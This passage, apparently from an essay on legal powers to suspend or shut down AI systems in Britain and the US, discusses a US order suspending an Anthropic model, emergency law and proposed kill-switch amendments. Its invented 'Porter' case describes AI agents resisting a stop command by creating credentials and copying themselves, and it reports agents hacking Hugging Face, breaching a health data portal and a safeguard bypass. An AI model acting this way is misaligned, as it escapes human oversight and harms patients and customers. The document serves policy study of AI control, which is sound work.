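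Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order was formally a limit on certain users, the mildest measure in the table, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone and left its older models running. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to comply immediately and had no reliable way to check each user's nationality.

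Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The replies stopped at 9:59 that evening, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. This is only one user's experience, but it suggests that a developer that controls its own model can suspend it worldwide within an evening.

The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling a company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Officials can issue one without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. S&P Global reported that Kessler, the official in charge of the department's export controls, also said such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

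It is doubtful that export law reaches this far. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the rules the department cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. It also questions whether someone who types a question and reads the answer has received an export. The weights stay on the company's computers, and the department has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

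The department could reply that a foreign company can use a model's answers to train a copy, as Anthropic itself has often complained. That worry is fair, but it would be a reason to control almost any advanced model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the order at least plausible on its face, but noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because those controls had not traditionally covered it.

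The two sides also disagreed about the danger. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that amounted to a working cyber weapon. Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor software flaws, all already known.

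Anthropic later identified the partner as Amazon and reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. One was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which publishes the weights of its Kimi models. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result. But if it is right, the suspension kept very little from a determined attacker, who could have downloaded Kimi K2.7, which no American official could recall.

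Nobody had agreed beforehand on how serious such a flaw must be before a government should act. Anthropic has since proposed a scoring system, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a technique on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. These criteria seem sensible, but a government would be unwise to let the companies it regulates decide the scores.

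The order harmed some customers more than others. Greenberg Traurig warned of interruptions for businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own tools, and noted that some software automatically adopts a developer's newest model. Legion, a legal technology company, sued the government on 23 June. It argued that every day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive, according to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. The claim is surprising because the model had been available for only three days, and no court tested it. The government lifted the order on 30 June, Anthropic restored access the next day, and Legion dropped the case, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records.

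The lawsuit, like many challenges to Hungary's emergency decrees, ended without a ruling on whether the order was lawful. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wants Congress to set out a clear and fair procedure first. Several bills now before Congress would create one.

### Suspending a model and changing what it does

When a company suspends a model, its users know at once. Willison's script received an error message that named the missing model, suggested an older one and linked to Anthropic's explanation. A change in how a model behaves is much easier to miss. Suppose a government, during a cyberattack on the banks, told developers to stop their chatbots from discussing which banks were short of cash. A customer who asked would get a vague answer and might never suspect that an official was involved.

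Changes to a model are also harder to inspect than changes to an Act. A minister who changes an Act by emergency regulations has to put the new wording before Parliament, where anyone can compare it with the old. A developer that retrains a model can show only billions of slightly different numbers. Outsiders can test the model's answers before and after, but they need to know roughly what to look for, and many models give varying answers to the same question even without retraining.

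Anthropic made a hidden change of this kind on its own initiative. When it released Fable 5, it made the model give less effective help with some requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. It had mentioned this in a long technical document, and there was an outcry when people noticed. Within two days the company apologised and promised that users would see when it passed a request to an older model, as Willison (2026) described in another post.

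Anthropic had a serious reason for the secrecy. People can probe a limit they can see, so a visible limit has to be more robust, which takes longer to build. Anthropic said that the hidden version had been quicker to introduce and would have affected very few harmless requests. A government facing an attack could make the same argument. But the argument only supports keeping the details of a filter secret, and a company can usually tell users that it has refused or redirected a request without explaining how it decided.

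A government order to modify a model could also be easier to keep secret than an order to suspend one. The letter of 12 June was confidential, and the public learned of it because Anthropic had to explain why its newest models were unavailable. If officials had instead asked for a small change in Fable 5's answers, the company could have complied without telling anyone.

The order eventually led to both kinds of change. To end the suspension of Fable 5, which lasted less than three weeks, Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter with no expiry date. Anthropic says that in more than 99 per cent of cases the filter blocks the technique Amazon reported. The company admitted that the filter would also block more programming requests that were harmless, and it tells users each time this happens. Within days, some users were complaining that the model had become worse at programming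 and refused basic questions about biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic said it would try to make the filter more precise over the following weeks.

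## Could ministers use the 2004 Act against an AI system? A worked example

In every order described so far, the company could do at least a crude version of what the government wanted. A system that its developer could not stop would be a harder problem. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is worded broadly enough that ministers might try to use it against such a system, though nobody designed it for that purpose.

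The following case is invented. A Californian company operates Porter, a service whose AI agents do office work for forty English hospital trusts and three British banks. In the hospitals the agents order drugs and book operations, and in the banks they look for fraud and freeze suspicious accounts. Porter runs from data centres in Slough, Ireland and Virginia.

At six on a Monday morning, the agents start freezing thousands of ordinary accounts and cancelling drug orders and operations that they have wrongly classed as duplicates. When staff reverse a change, the agents make it again. The developer sends a stop command, but some agents have already created new login credentials and started copies of themselves on rented servers. The developer's engineers think they need three days to find them all.

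Incidents with some of these features have already happened. The Federation of American Scientists' notice *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* mentions two. In the first, hundreds of OpenAI agents used unapproved message boards to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In the second, another OpenAI agent got into the data portal of Australia's public healthcare system.

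### Is it an emergency?

Porter's failure probably counts as an emergency. The harms listed in section 19 include injury, disruption of health services and disruption of the supply of money, and the agents are causing or threatening all three. Serious damage in a single English region would be enough, even though the fault began on a computer in Virginia.

A smaller failure might not qualify. If the agents had cancelled a few dozen appointments at two hospitals, ministers would struggle to call the damage serious on a regional scale. If the agents had left drugs and payments alone but published the medical records of a million patients, they would have done those patients serious harm, but loss of privacy is not on the Act's list. Ministers would have to argue that the breach might lead to a listed harm, such as illness among people who then avoided their doctors.

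The Act's separate heading for national security would be of little use, because it covers only war and terrorism, and an AI system that malfunctions on its own is neither. The answer might change if a hostile state had tampered with Porter, but nobody would know on the Monday morning whether one had. This gap matters most for a system that endangered only military or intelligence secrets.

Ministers could also act before any harm occurred, if an emergency was "about to occur". A warning from the developer on Sunday night that the agents were preparing to cancel orders would probably be enough, but a warning from researchers that such agents might do so within a year would not.

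### Is it urgent, and would existing law do?

Ministers could easily show urgency while patients are missing their drugs. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government said that a major incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are designed to handle. The Home Secretary could therefore probably justify acting alone if an Order in Council could not be made until the afternoon.

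Whether new rules are necessary is less clear. If the developer was able and willing to suspend Porter within an evening, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, a telephone call might be enough. Ministers would need regulations if the company refused or feared that its customers would sue, or if other people also had to act.

Ministers already have strong powers over Porter's customers. The National Health Service Act 2006 lets the health secretary give directions to English hospitals in an emergency. Financial regulators can order a bank to stop using a supplier immediately, and can also give orders to the supplier if the Treasury has designated it as critical to the financial system. So ministers could probably have Porter disconnected from most of the affected hospitals and banks without using Part 2.

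The companies behind the service are harder to reach. Four other laws look relevant, but Parliament wrote each for a different problem.

| Law | Whom it reaches | What it could do about Porter | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 | Hospitals, utilities and other essential services, and some digital companies such as cloud providers | Regulators can demand information and order better security | Leaves out banks, and may not cover AI models |
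| Communications Act 2003, with telecoms security powers added in 2021 | Telephone and internet networks | Ministers can make networks stop using a named supplier, or have Ofcom restrict a network to protect public safety | Gives no power over the developer or its customers |
| Online Safety Act 2023 | Mainly search engines and services where users share content | Ofcom can ask a court to have internet providers block a service | Deals with illegal and harmful content, not errors in a hospital's drug orders |
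| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Buyers and sellers of companies and other assets | Ministers can block or undo a purchase, or set conditions on it | Needs a purchase or similar deal |

The network security rules come closest, but it is uncertain whether they apply to AI. In August 2026 Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill to find out whether its definition of a digital service included large language models and chatbots, according to UK Parliament. Porter might count as a cloud service, since customers use it over the internet. Even if it does, regulators mostly use these rules to make a company improve its security over weeks or months.

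The telecoms power is stronger, and ministers have used it. In 2022 they ordered British networks to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from their 5G systems by the end of 2027. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, notes that under this law ministers must publicly designate the supplier as a security risk, which is a useful safeguard against abuse. But the power is for telecoms, while Porter supplies hospitals and banks, and the five-year deadline suggests that the power normally works slowly.

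Ministers could therefore say that existing law "might be insufficiently effective", which is all the Act requires. Their case would be weaker if every hospital and bank had already disconnected Porter and the remaining copies were doing no harm.

### What the regulations might order

After the required statement about the emergency, the regulations might contain the following, for the whole United Kingdom and for seven days:

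- **The developer** must stop Porter from starting new tasks for British customers within an hour. It must give the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyberattacks, a list of those customers and of every credential the agents are known to hold.
- **The host** must suspend every copy of Porter on its computers in Slough, keep the files and activity records as evidence, and leave other customers' services running.
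- **Internet providers** must block traffic between hospitals or banks and any address on a list that the Centre updates every hour.
- **Hospitals and banks** must cut Porter off from drug orders, bookings and accounts. A hospital may delay this by up to twelve hours for a particular task if a senior doctor certifies that a sudden stop would be more dangerous.
- **The Centre's staff** may enter any server in the country that is running a copy of Porter and stop it, and the Computer Misuse Act 1990 does not apply to them when they do.
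- **Customers** may not sue a company for breaking a contract if it did so to obey these regulations.

Only the fifth item disapplies an Act, the Computer Misuse Act, which makes it a crime to interfere with someone else's computer without permission. Unless it were disapplied, officials who broke into a rented server would need some other authority, perhaps an intelligence warrant. The other items are orders to companies and public bodies, and a change to ordinary contract law. Ministers would need Part 2 mostly to give orders quickly to many different people, and much less to override Acts of Parliament.

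These orders would probably pass the proportionality test, because they are short, leave unrelated services alone and allow for patients' safety. Closing the whole Slough data centre would be harder to defend unless the host could not separate Porter from everything else.

### Where the orders might fail

The order to the developer has the weakest legal basis. Regulations may do anything an Act could do, and an Act can make rules for people abroad, but section 23 requires regulations to name the parts of the country in which they have effect, and the furthest places section 22 mentions are the sea and seabed around Britain. Courts also presume that British law does not bind foreigners abroad unless its wording makes clear that it does. A British subsidiary of the developer would have to obey, but it might not have access to the model.

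The penalties would do little to enforce the order. A magistrates' court in England could impose an unlimited fine, and a Scottish court could impose one of up to £5,000, but either would be difficult to collect from a company with no British assets. The maximum prison sentence is three months. The extradition treaty between Britain and the United States generally covers only offences punishable by a year or more in prison, so the United States would probably not extradite an American executive who ignored the order.

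In September 2026 the Cabinet Office also raised the problem of foreign computers, telling the BBC that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere" (quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). This is a good reason not to expect one country to contain a dangerous model. The argument is weaker in Porter's case, because the agents do their damage through connections to British hospitals and banks, which people in Britain can cut. But if the copies abroad started attacking other British targets, disconnecting Porter's customers would no longer be enough.

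A more basic problem is that, when no emergency is at hand, ministers cannot use Part 2 to make a host build a way to suspend one customer's AI system, or to make a developer keep an up-to-date list of the hospitals it serves. On the Monday morning, the regulations might therefore require Porter's host to do something it had no technical means of doing. Hospitals cannot count on help from Part 2 either. The Cabinet Office tells planners at every level not to assume that emergency powers will be available.

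Officials might not know who depended on Porter. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, told MPs in June 2026 that she had spent seven years asking how far the government relied on Amazon and Microsoft for cloud computing, and that nobody tracked this across departments. Her speech is in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). If the government has no such record for its two largest cloud suppliers, it seems unlikely to have one for an AI service that individual hospitals bought.

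Even an order that worked would hurt people. Staff who had not booked operations by hand for two years would have to start again that morning, and a bank without its fraud checks might have to slow every payment or let more thefts through. The twelve-hour exception for hospitals deals with part of this, but it leaves some agents running.

The developer could also go to court. Human rights law protects the property of companies, including foreign ones, but judges accept temporary restrictions more readily than permanent seizure. A week's suspension would probably survive a challenge. Ministers would find it much harder to defend ordering the host to destroy Porter's files without compensation, even though section 22 expressly allows property to be destroyed on those terms.

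Free expression would matter a great deal for a chatbot that millions of people use to find information or write, but little for software that orders drugs. In *Yıldırım v Turkey* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated free expression when a Turkish court blocked all of Google Sites, a website-hosting service, to block one offending page. British judges must take the European Court's decisions into account. An order to block a whole chatbot because of one dangerous use would be open to the same objection, particularly if the developer could have blocked that use alone.

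### Does the government have the powers it needs?

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that studies extreme risks, concluded in a September 2025 report that ministers lacked "the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", as quoted by Whittaker in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. The report also called the present safeguards, which rely heavily on AI companies' voluntary promises, "imperfect and fragile".

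Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that ministers might have only hours to act and would be relying on laws 20 or 50 years old that were not intended for AI. He imagined officials trying to use their powers and finding that they had no real effect.

The report made 34 proposals, which the Centre hoped the government would include in its long-delayed AI bill. Under these, ministers could demand information from AI companies in an emergency, direct their actions, and restrict public access to their models. Companies would have to report serious security incidents, and the government would hold regular exercises with leading companies. The Centre modelled this on Britain's approach to biological threats, which covers anticipating, preventing, preparing for and responding to them.

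Shaffer Shane presented this as an alternative to regulating the models themselves. Britain wants American AI companies' investment and good relations with Washington, where many people dislike the European Union's rules. He accepted that the result would be "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want", and asked how Britain should prepare for that.

The Centre's finding goes slightly too far as a statement of law, because Part 2 would probably let ministers order Porter's host to suspend it. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, also goes slightly too far in Hansard's *Preparedness for National Emergencies* (2026) when he says there is "no big red button" to shut down a dangerous data centre. Ministers could probably order one to close in a sufficiently serious emergency, but nobody has to make sure beforehand that the order would work. Shaffer Shane's image of the unattached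 lever is therefore more accurate than the claim that the powers do not exist.

The proposals on incident reports and exercises therefore seem more useful than another broad power to give orders. They would give officials the customer lists, contacts and practice that Part 2 cannot supply. A British Act could also state that it applies to companies abroad, though that would not make a company with no staff or assets in Britain obey it.

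The government's plans have treated AI mainly as a slow-moving problem. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register, the public list of risks that guides emergency planning, would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the 2025 register referred to AI as a "chronic risk", a category for medium- and long-term challenges, but he did not say whether the next one would include those scenarios. He added that the science department's separate AI risk register did include loss of control (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

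The label "chronic risk" suits gradual changes such as job losses, but it fits Porter badly. The government seems to have changed its position since then. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It also said it would consider stronger legal protection for hospitals and utilities against loss of control.

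### Using the Act to lift limits on AI

Ministers could also use Part 2 to do the opposite and deploy an AI system where the law would normally forbid it. Suppose, in a second invented case, that a new disease is filling hospitals. A company has a model that may predict which patients will need intensive care, but the company wants the medical records of everyone in England, and the regulator has not approved the model for use on patients. Emergency regulations could disapply the data protection rules and the rules on testing medical software that stand in the way.

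There would be pressure to do this. During the pandemic officials often could not get the data they needed. In a parliamentary debate recorded on the Westminster Brief's *Government Resilience Action Plan* page, one speaker recalled that the national statistician had told the Covid-19 Inquiry that his office had no formal role in preparing for emergencies, and complained that departments still did not share data freely. The government is already keen to use AI to defend its own computer systems. By October 2026 two trials had helped it find and fix more than a thousand possible weaknesses in them, according to the Cabinet Office. In a cyberattack on the banks, ministers might well want a model to search customers' transactions for signs of the attackers.

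Existing law would often be enough. In March 2020 the health secretary used regulations from 2002 to require health bodies to share confidential patient information for work on the coronavirus. The medicines regulator can allow exceptional use of a medical device that has not been through the normal checks. Ministers would need Part 2 mainly for something these laws do not permit, such as letting the company keep the records to train later models.

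If Parliament passed new safety duties for AI companies, ministers could use Part 2 to lift those too, because section 23 protects only the Human Rights Act and Part 2 itself. Even if an AI Act gave ministers only a narrow power to suspend systems, with a right of appeal to a judge, they could try to disapply that right in an emergency. No rule would exempt it, but ministers would have to show that disapplying it was proportionate, and patients could still rely on their right to privacy under the Human Rights Act.

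Lifting a limit is also much easier than stopping Porter. The company wants to use the records, so ministers would not have to threaten anyone abroad, and the emergency would not have to involve AI. The effects may last far longer than 30 days, because section 26 preserves whatever people did before the regulations lapsed, and a model trained on patients' records would keep what it had learned from them. Ministers could require the company to delete the records and any model trained on them at the end, but Part 2 does not oblige them to.

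## The British proposals of 2026 for a last-resort power over AI

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act gives ministers no power to make a data centre prepare for a shutdown before an emergency begins. In June 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, asked the House of Commons to add such a power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government had introduced in November 2025 to update the 2018 network security rules. His new clause 12 would have allowed ministers to take "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems running in them.

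Sobel worked on the proposal with ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes his warning that such an AI, beyond human control, "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts". Eleven other MPs had sponsored the clause by early June: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and an independent. Sobel also belongs to a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians who back ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI, though backing the call does not commit a member to this clause.

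### What would count as an AI emergency

The full text is in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Before ordering a shutdown, the Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- there is a "security or operational compromise" of a relevant network or information system, broadly the computers behind essential services such as hospitals and electricity;
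- an AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" caused the compromise or contributed to it;
- the compromise poses a catastrophic risk.

"Reasonable grounds" is a stricter test than the 2004 Act's, which requires ministers only to be "satisfied". A court could examine the evidence and decide whether it justified the belief.

The definition of catastrophic risk could include events that few people would call catastrophes. It covers any risk with a "reasonable likelihood" of causing or contributing to severe, large-scale harm to human life, a significant weakening of national security, or large-scale disruption to essential services. Three days without hospital bookings across much of England could count as such a disruption.

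In other ways the test is surprisingly narrow, as a few invented cases show.

| Case | Would it count? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Porter, the office system imagined earlier, cancels drug orders and operations at forty hospital trusts | Probably | Its agents have compromised hospital systems and threaten large-scale disruption |
| Criminals use a public chatbot to write part of the code for an attack on the electricity grid | Yes, if the chatbot runs in a British data centre | The AI only has to contribute, and people may be directing it |
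| A public chatbot helps someone make a dangerous virus | No | The chatbot has not compromised any essential service's computers |
| A model still in training in Slough starts to evade its developer's controls | Probably not | The developer has not yet made the model available to the public or to essential services |
| A model that runs only in Virginia attacks British hospitals | Doubtful | The clause relies on a definition of data centres in British rules, and there would be no British one to close |

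Sobel told MPs on 2 June that the power would cover two threats, AI-driven cyberattacks and the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres. He also said that ministers could act on "sufficient evidence that things will go wrong", according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). But the clause applies only if a compromise already exists and the AI system is already available to "a substantial number of individuals" in the country or to essential services. If a company trained a superintelligent model in Britain, ministers would probably have no power over it under this clause before its release.

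Superintelligence appears only in a list of subjects that ministers would have to cover in a report to Parliament every six months. ControlAI hoped this would be the first legal definition of superintelligence, and it may have been, but it would not have affected when ministers could order a shutdown.

The focus on compromised networks probably arose because an amendment must fit the subject of its bill, and this bill was about cyber security.

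### A power with one setting

The clause lets ministers order a shutdown but no milder measure, such as telling a host to slow a system down, bar certain users or go back to an earlier version. They could perhaps order these milder measures when enforcing the rules against a company that was breaking them.

Ministers would also not have to show that a shutdown was necessary or proportionate, as they must for emergency regulations under the 2004 Act. The clause does not state that the data centre they close must be the one running the dangerous system. In the electricity grid example, the criminals might have stopped using the chatbot a week earlier. Shutting it down would then not help the grid, but the three conditions would still be met.

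The courts would impose some limits through judicial review and human rights law. But the proposals could easily have included a sentence requiring ministers to choose the least harmful measure likely to work.

### Preparing data centres in advance

The best part of the clause deals with preparation for an emergency. If ministers took the power, they would also have to make rules for data centres that train or run AI. Operators would have to keep equipment that could carry out a shutdown, maintain a secure channel for receiving the order, and practise the shutdown regularly.

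This is a good answer to the problem Porter's host faced when it received a lawful order it had no technical means of obeying. It also fits the government's stated preference for specific laws over general emergency powers.

But an enemy could also use shutdown equipment, and two MPs described a similar danger in the same debate on 16 June. Sir Iain Duncan Smith, a Conservative, warned that many imported Chinese communications components contain kill switches. Matt Western, who chairs the joint committee on national security strategy, recalled that Norway and Denmark had found such switches in hundreds of buses imported from China (Hansard). An attacker who gained control of the minister's secure channel might be able to shut down the data centres that hospitals depend on. Telephoning an order to a trained duty manager would be slower than using an automatic switch but probably safer. The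 clause leaves the choice between them to later regulations.

The offence in the clause is also mostly about preparation. An operator would commit it by breaking the rules on equipment, channels, exercises or restarting. Disobeying a shutdown order is not expressly an offence, although the regulations could make it one. The clause sets no penalties. If ministers reasonably believed that someone had committed the offence, was committing it or might be about to, they or anyone they designated could close premises, turn off systems and take "any other action necessary to control the risk".

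### Reports, restarts and the High Court

Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the Secretary of State would have to give Parliament a report on the order and the reasons for it. The minister would also have to take "all reasonable steps" to arrange a debate in each House. Sobel's clause doesn't provide for a vote, so a shutdown would continue even if every speaker opposed it. Emergency regulations under the 2004 Act, by contrast, lapse unless both Houses approve them within seven days of being laid before Parliament.

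There is a case for not requiring a vote. Members of Parliament could hardly assess the technical evidence in a week, and in a hurried vote they might switch a dangerous system back on. The report also has to reach Parliament sooner than it might under the 2004 Act, because the seven days run from the order. But the case against a vote weakens the longer a shutdown lasts, and the clause sets no expiry date.

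A shutdown would instead end through a process that ministers would design. Before a data centre could reopen, its operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. These conditions are sensible, but the data centre would stay closed until somebody decided they had been met, and the clause does not specify who would decide or set a deadline. It also provides only for restarting data centres, so if ministers had shut down one AI system and left the data centre running, the system's developer would have no stated way to get it back into service.

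The clause expressly gives companies rights to written reasons and a hearing only when officials use the enforcement powers, so a company might be better off refusing a shutdown order than obeying it. Suppose ministers order Porter's host to close its Slough data centre. If the host does so within the hour, it has no express right to written reasons or a hearing. If it refuses, and officials come in and turn off the machines, it is entitled to written reasons and can then ask the High Court to cancel or vary what ministers have required, or to award compensation.

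This was presumably a drafting mistake, and ministers could have corrected it in the regulations. In the meantime, a host that complied could still seek judicial review, though a judge could rarely award compensation. Hospitals and other customers would have no special right to a hearing in either case.

Much else depended on the regulations. Under the clause, these "may confer" the power, so ministers could have done nothing even if Parliament had passed it. Sobel was asking MPs to approve a power to close data centres before anyone had written most of the rules for using it, although it was not a Henry VIII power.

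### The government's answer in the Commons

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told MPs on 16 June that the bill already contained a suitable power. Ministers could direct a regulated organisation if an actual or threatened compromise of its systems created a risk to national security. He said this might mean ordering it "to cease using and isolate an AI model" (Hansard, 2026). He called the power a backstop and said it was designed to be proportionate.

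That would deal with part of Porter's failure, since ministers could tell hospital trusts to disconnect the agents. It also improves on Sobel's clause by covering threatened compromises as well as actual ones. However, a model can keep running after a hospital is ordered to stop using it. The bill also regulates data centres, so ministers might be able to direct the host, but perhaps only if the host's own systems were compromised or under threat. They would also have to treat a malfunction with no enemy behind it as a matter of national security. The minister did not claim that the power would make anyone install equipment or practise.

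Parliament might not see every direction either. At a committee sitting in February, a member asked whether someone in Parliament would be able to scrutinise directions even when ministers had to redact them, and the minister answered "Yes". But a letter nine days later said only that the government would lay copies before Parliament by default, with an exception for cases where national security made this impossible (Hansard). Sobel's clause has no such exception.

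MPs did not vote on new clause 12. According to Hansard, they voted on three other proposals that day and rejected all of them. A proposal for a strategy to reduce the risks of relying on foreign technology lost by 77 votes to 255, and one for a register of foreign states that threaten British networks lost by 151 to 258. The third, which would have restricted the sharing of information with countries that cannot guarantee a fair trial, lost by 162 to 246. The bill then went to the Lords without MPs voting on it as a whole.

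### The Lords version and the government's refusal

On 1 September, peers began examining the bill in detail in Grand Committee, where members debate amendments but do not vote on them. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a last-resort power of his own, which its supporters called a "vital safety net". Fadilpašić (2026), in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, described its target as systems used in the United Kingdom, whereas Sobel had started from the data centre. A power based on where a system is used could, at least in law, apply to a model running in Virginia, but ministers would still need someone within their reach to carry out the order.

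At the same time, Clement-Jones was trying to remove a small Henry VIII power from the bill. The government has to publish regular reports on how the network security laws are working, and clause 40 would let the Secretary of State amend the Act by regulations to change what those reports cover. According to UK Parliament, he was following up a recommendation from the Lords committee that examines powers given to ministers. His objection is consistent with asking for a power to shut down AI systems, because someone who wants ministers to have a strong emergency power has all the more reason to stop them from changing the Act that controls it.

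Some critics thought a shutdown power would not address the larger problem of dependence on foreign technology. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported the argument that British firms also need to reduce this dependence, since a British shutdown power would not prevent systems from being switched off from abroad. Chi Onwurah had made a similar point in June, reminding MPs that the American government had just withdrawn foreigners' access to Fable 5. The Conservative spokesman replied in that debate that full independence was impossible in a global market. He was probably right, but dependence also makes a shutdown power harder to use. If hospitals have no alternative to a foreign system, ministers will hesitate to turn it off even when it is doing harm.

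According to Slashdot, the government had rejected the proposal by 11 September, mainly because a British block would not affect copies of a model abroad.

This is in tension with what Narayan said in June. If copies abroad make a British shutdown futile, they also limit what can be achieved by the directions he offered as the alternative. The government could reply that the two powers have different aims, since a direction to a hospital protects the hospital wherever the model is running, while a shutdown tries to stop the model itself. That is a reasonable argument for starting with the customers, but a poor one for having no shutdown power, because a model running in Slough may be attacking people who are not its customers.

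Sobel wants to address the problem of foreign copies through international agreement. He wants AI safety to be part of Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Even if the talks go well, an agreement would probably take years and would still need national laws to put it into effect.

### The government's own amendment

The government's position changed in October. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement of 12 October, Narayan (2026) told MPs that Britain could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their models. He said ministers were considering how to strengthen the bill against loss of control. His examples were finding and reporting near misses, reducing AI risks that spread across organisations, and learning from incidents. They did not include a power to shut systems down. On the same day he urged developers: "if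 you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Cabinet Office).

A week later, on 19 October, the government proposed an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described its purpose modestly, as helping the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow.

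Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thought the wording went much further. In her account, the government would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make developers test their own models, and it could penalise companies that refused. The bill would reach foreign developers through their British customers. If an energy company or a data centre used a model, the model and its developer could both come under the bill as a critical supplier, even if the customer's tool was built on an open-weight model.

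The two accounts are compatible, because officials investigating an incident might well need to inspect the developer and test its model. Porter shows why the government might want this, since neither the 2004 Act nor Sobel's clause lets ministers examine a Californian developer's agents before they go wrong. Under the government's amendment, Porter's developer could perhaps have become a critical supplier to the hospital trusts and been required to test how its agents responded to a stop command. Even if Britain could not collect a penalty abroad, a company that wanted to keep forty hospital trusts as customers would have good reason to cooperate. The developer of an open-weight model would have much less reason, and might not know that a British energy company was using the model.

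Smith's main complaint was that Parliament would have too little chance to scrutinise the clause. The government introduced it at the last stage where either House could make substantial changes, and she expected Monday 26 October to be the only real opportunity to examine it. MPs had finished their detailed work on the bill four months earlier. The promised consultation would let companies comment, but it would not let Parliament rewrite the regulations.

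The complaint is fair. Sobel's clause was at least public for two weeks before MPs debated it, and anyone could read its conditions for an emergency. But if ministers misused a power to inspect and test, they would waste a company's time, which is much less harmful than an unjustified shutdown that might stop a hospital from ordering drugs. Parliament can reasonably accept looser limits on inspection, but members should still have had more time to decide what those limits should be.

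Smith also worried that more regulation would delay Britain's access to new models. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the European Union. That gap between Britain and the EU is fairly small given how much stricter the EU's AI rules are, so one more British law may have only a modest effect on releases.

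Her point about defence is stronger. That same week, someone used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate is used by 70 per cent of websites. The British government also uses such models to repair its software. The point matters even more for a shutdown power than for the inspections Smith was criticising, because a minister who turned off a leading model during a cyberattack could take it away from the people repairing the damage.

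### The bill in November

The government made some concessions on other parts of the bill. Along with the AI amendment, it promised to limit international information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). That partly addressed the concern about unfair trials abroad behind a proposal that MPs had voted down in June.

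The government also lost two votes in the Lords in October, according to *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026). Peers called for a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's cyber security, much like the one the Commons had rejected, and for regular reviews of whether the legislation was fit for purpose. The reviews are similar to the expiry date that the Lords wanted for Part 2 in 2004, but weaker.

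On 16 November the bill was still before Parliament, with a major vote due on the 24th. The Commons must agree to any change the Lords make, and in 2004 it used that stage to remove the expiry date. Neither of the October defeats concerned a shutdown power or would make a data centre prepare for one.

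## The AI Kill Switch Act and other American proposals

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the best-known American shutdown bill, would require the largest AI companies to keep a working means of shutting down their systems and would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order them to use it. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test.

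### Which companies and models it covers

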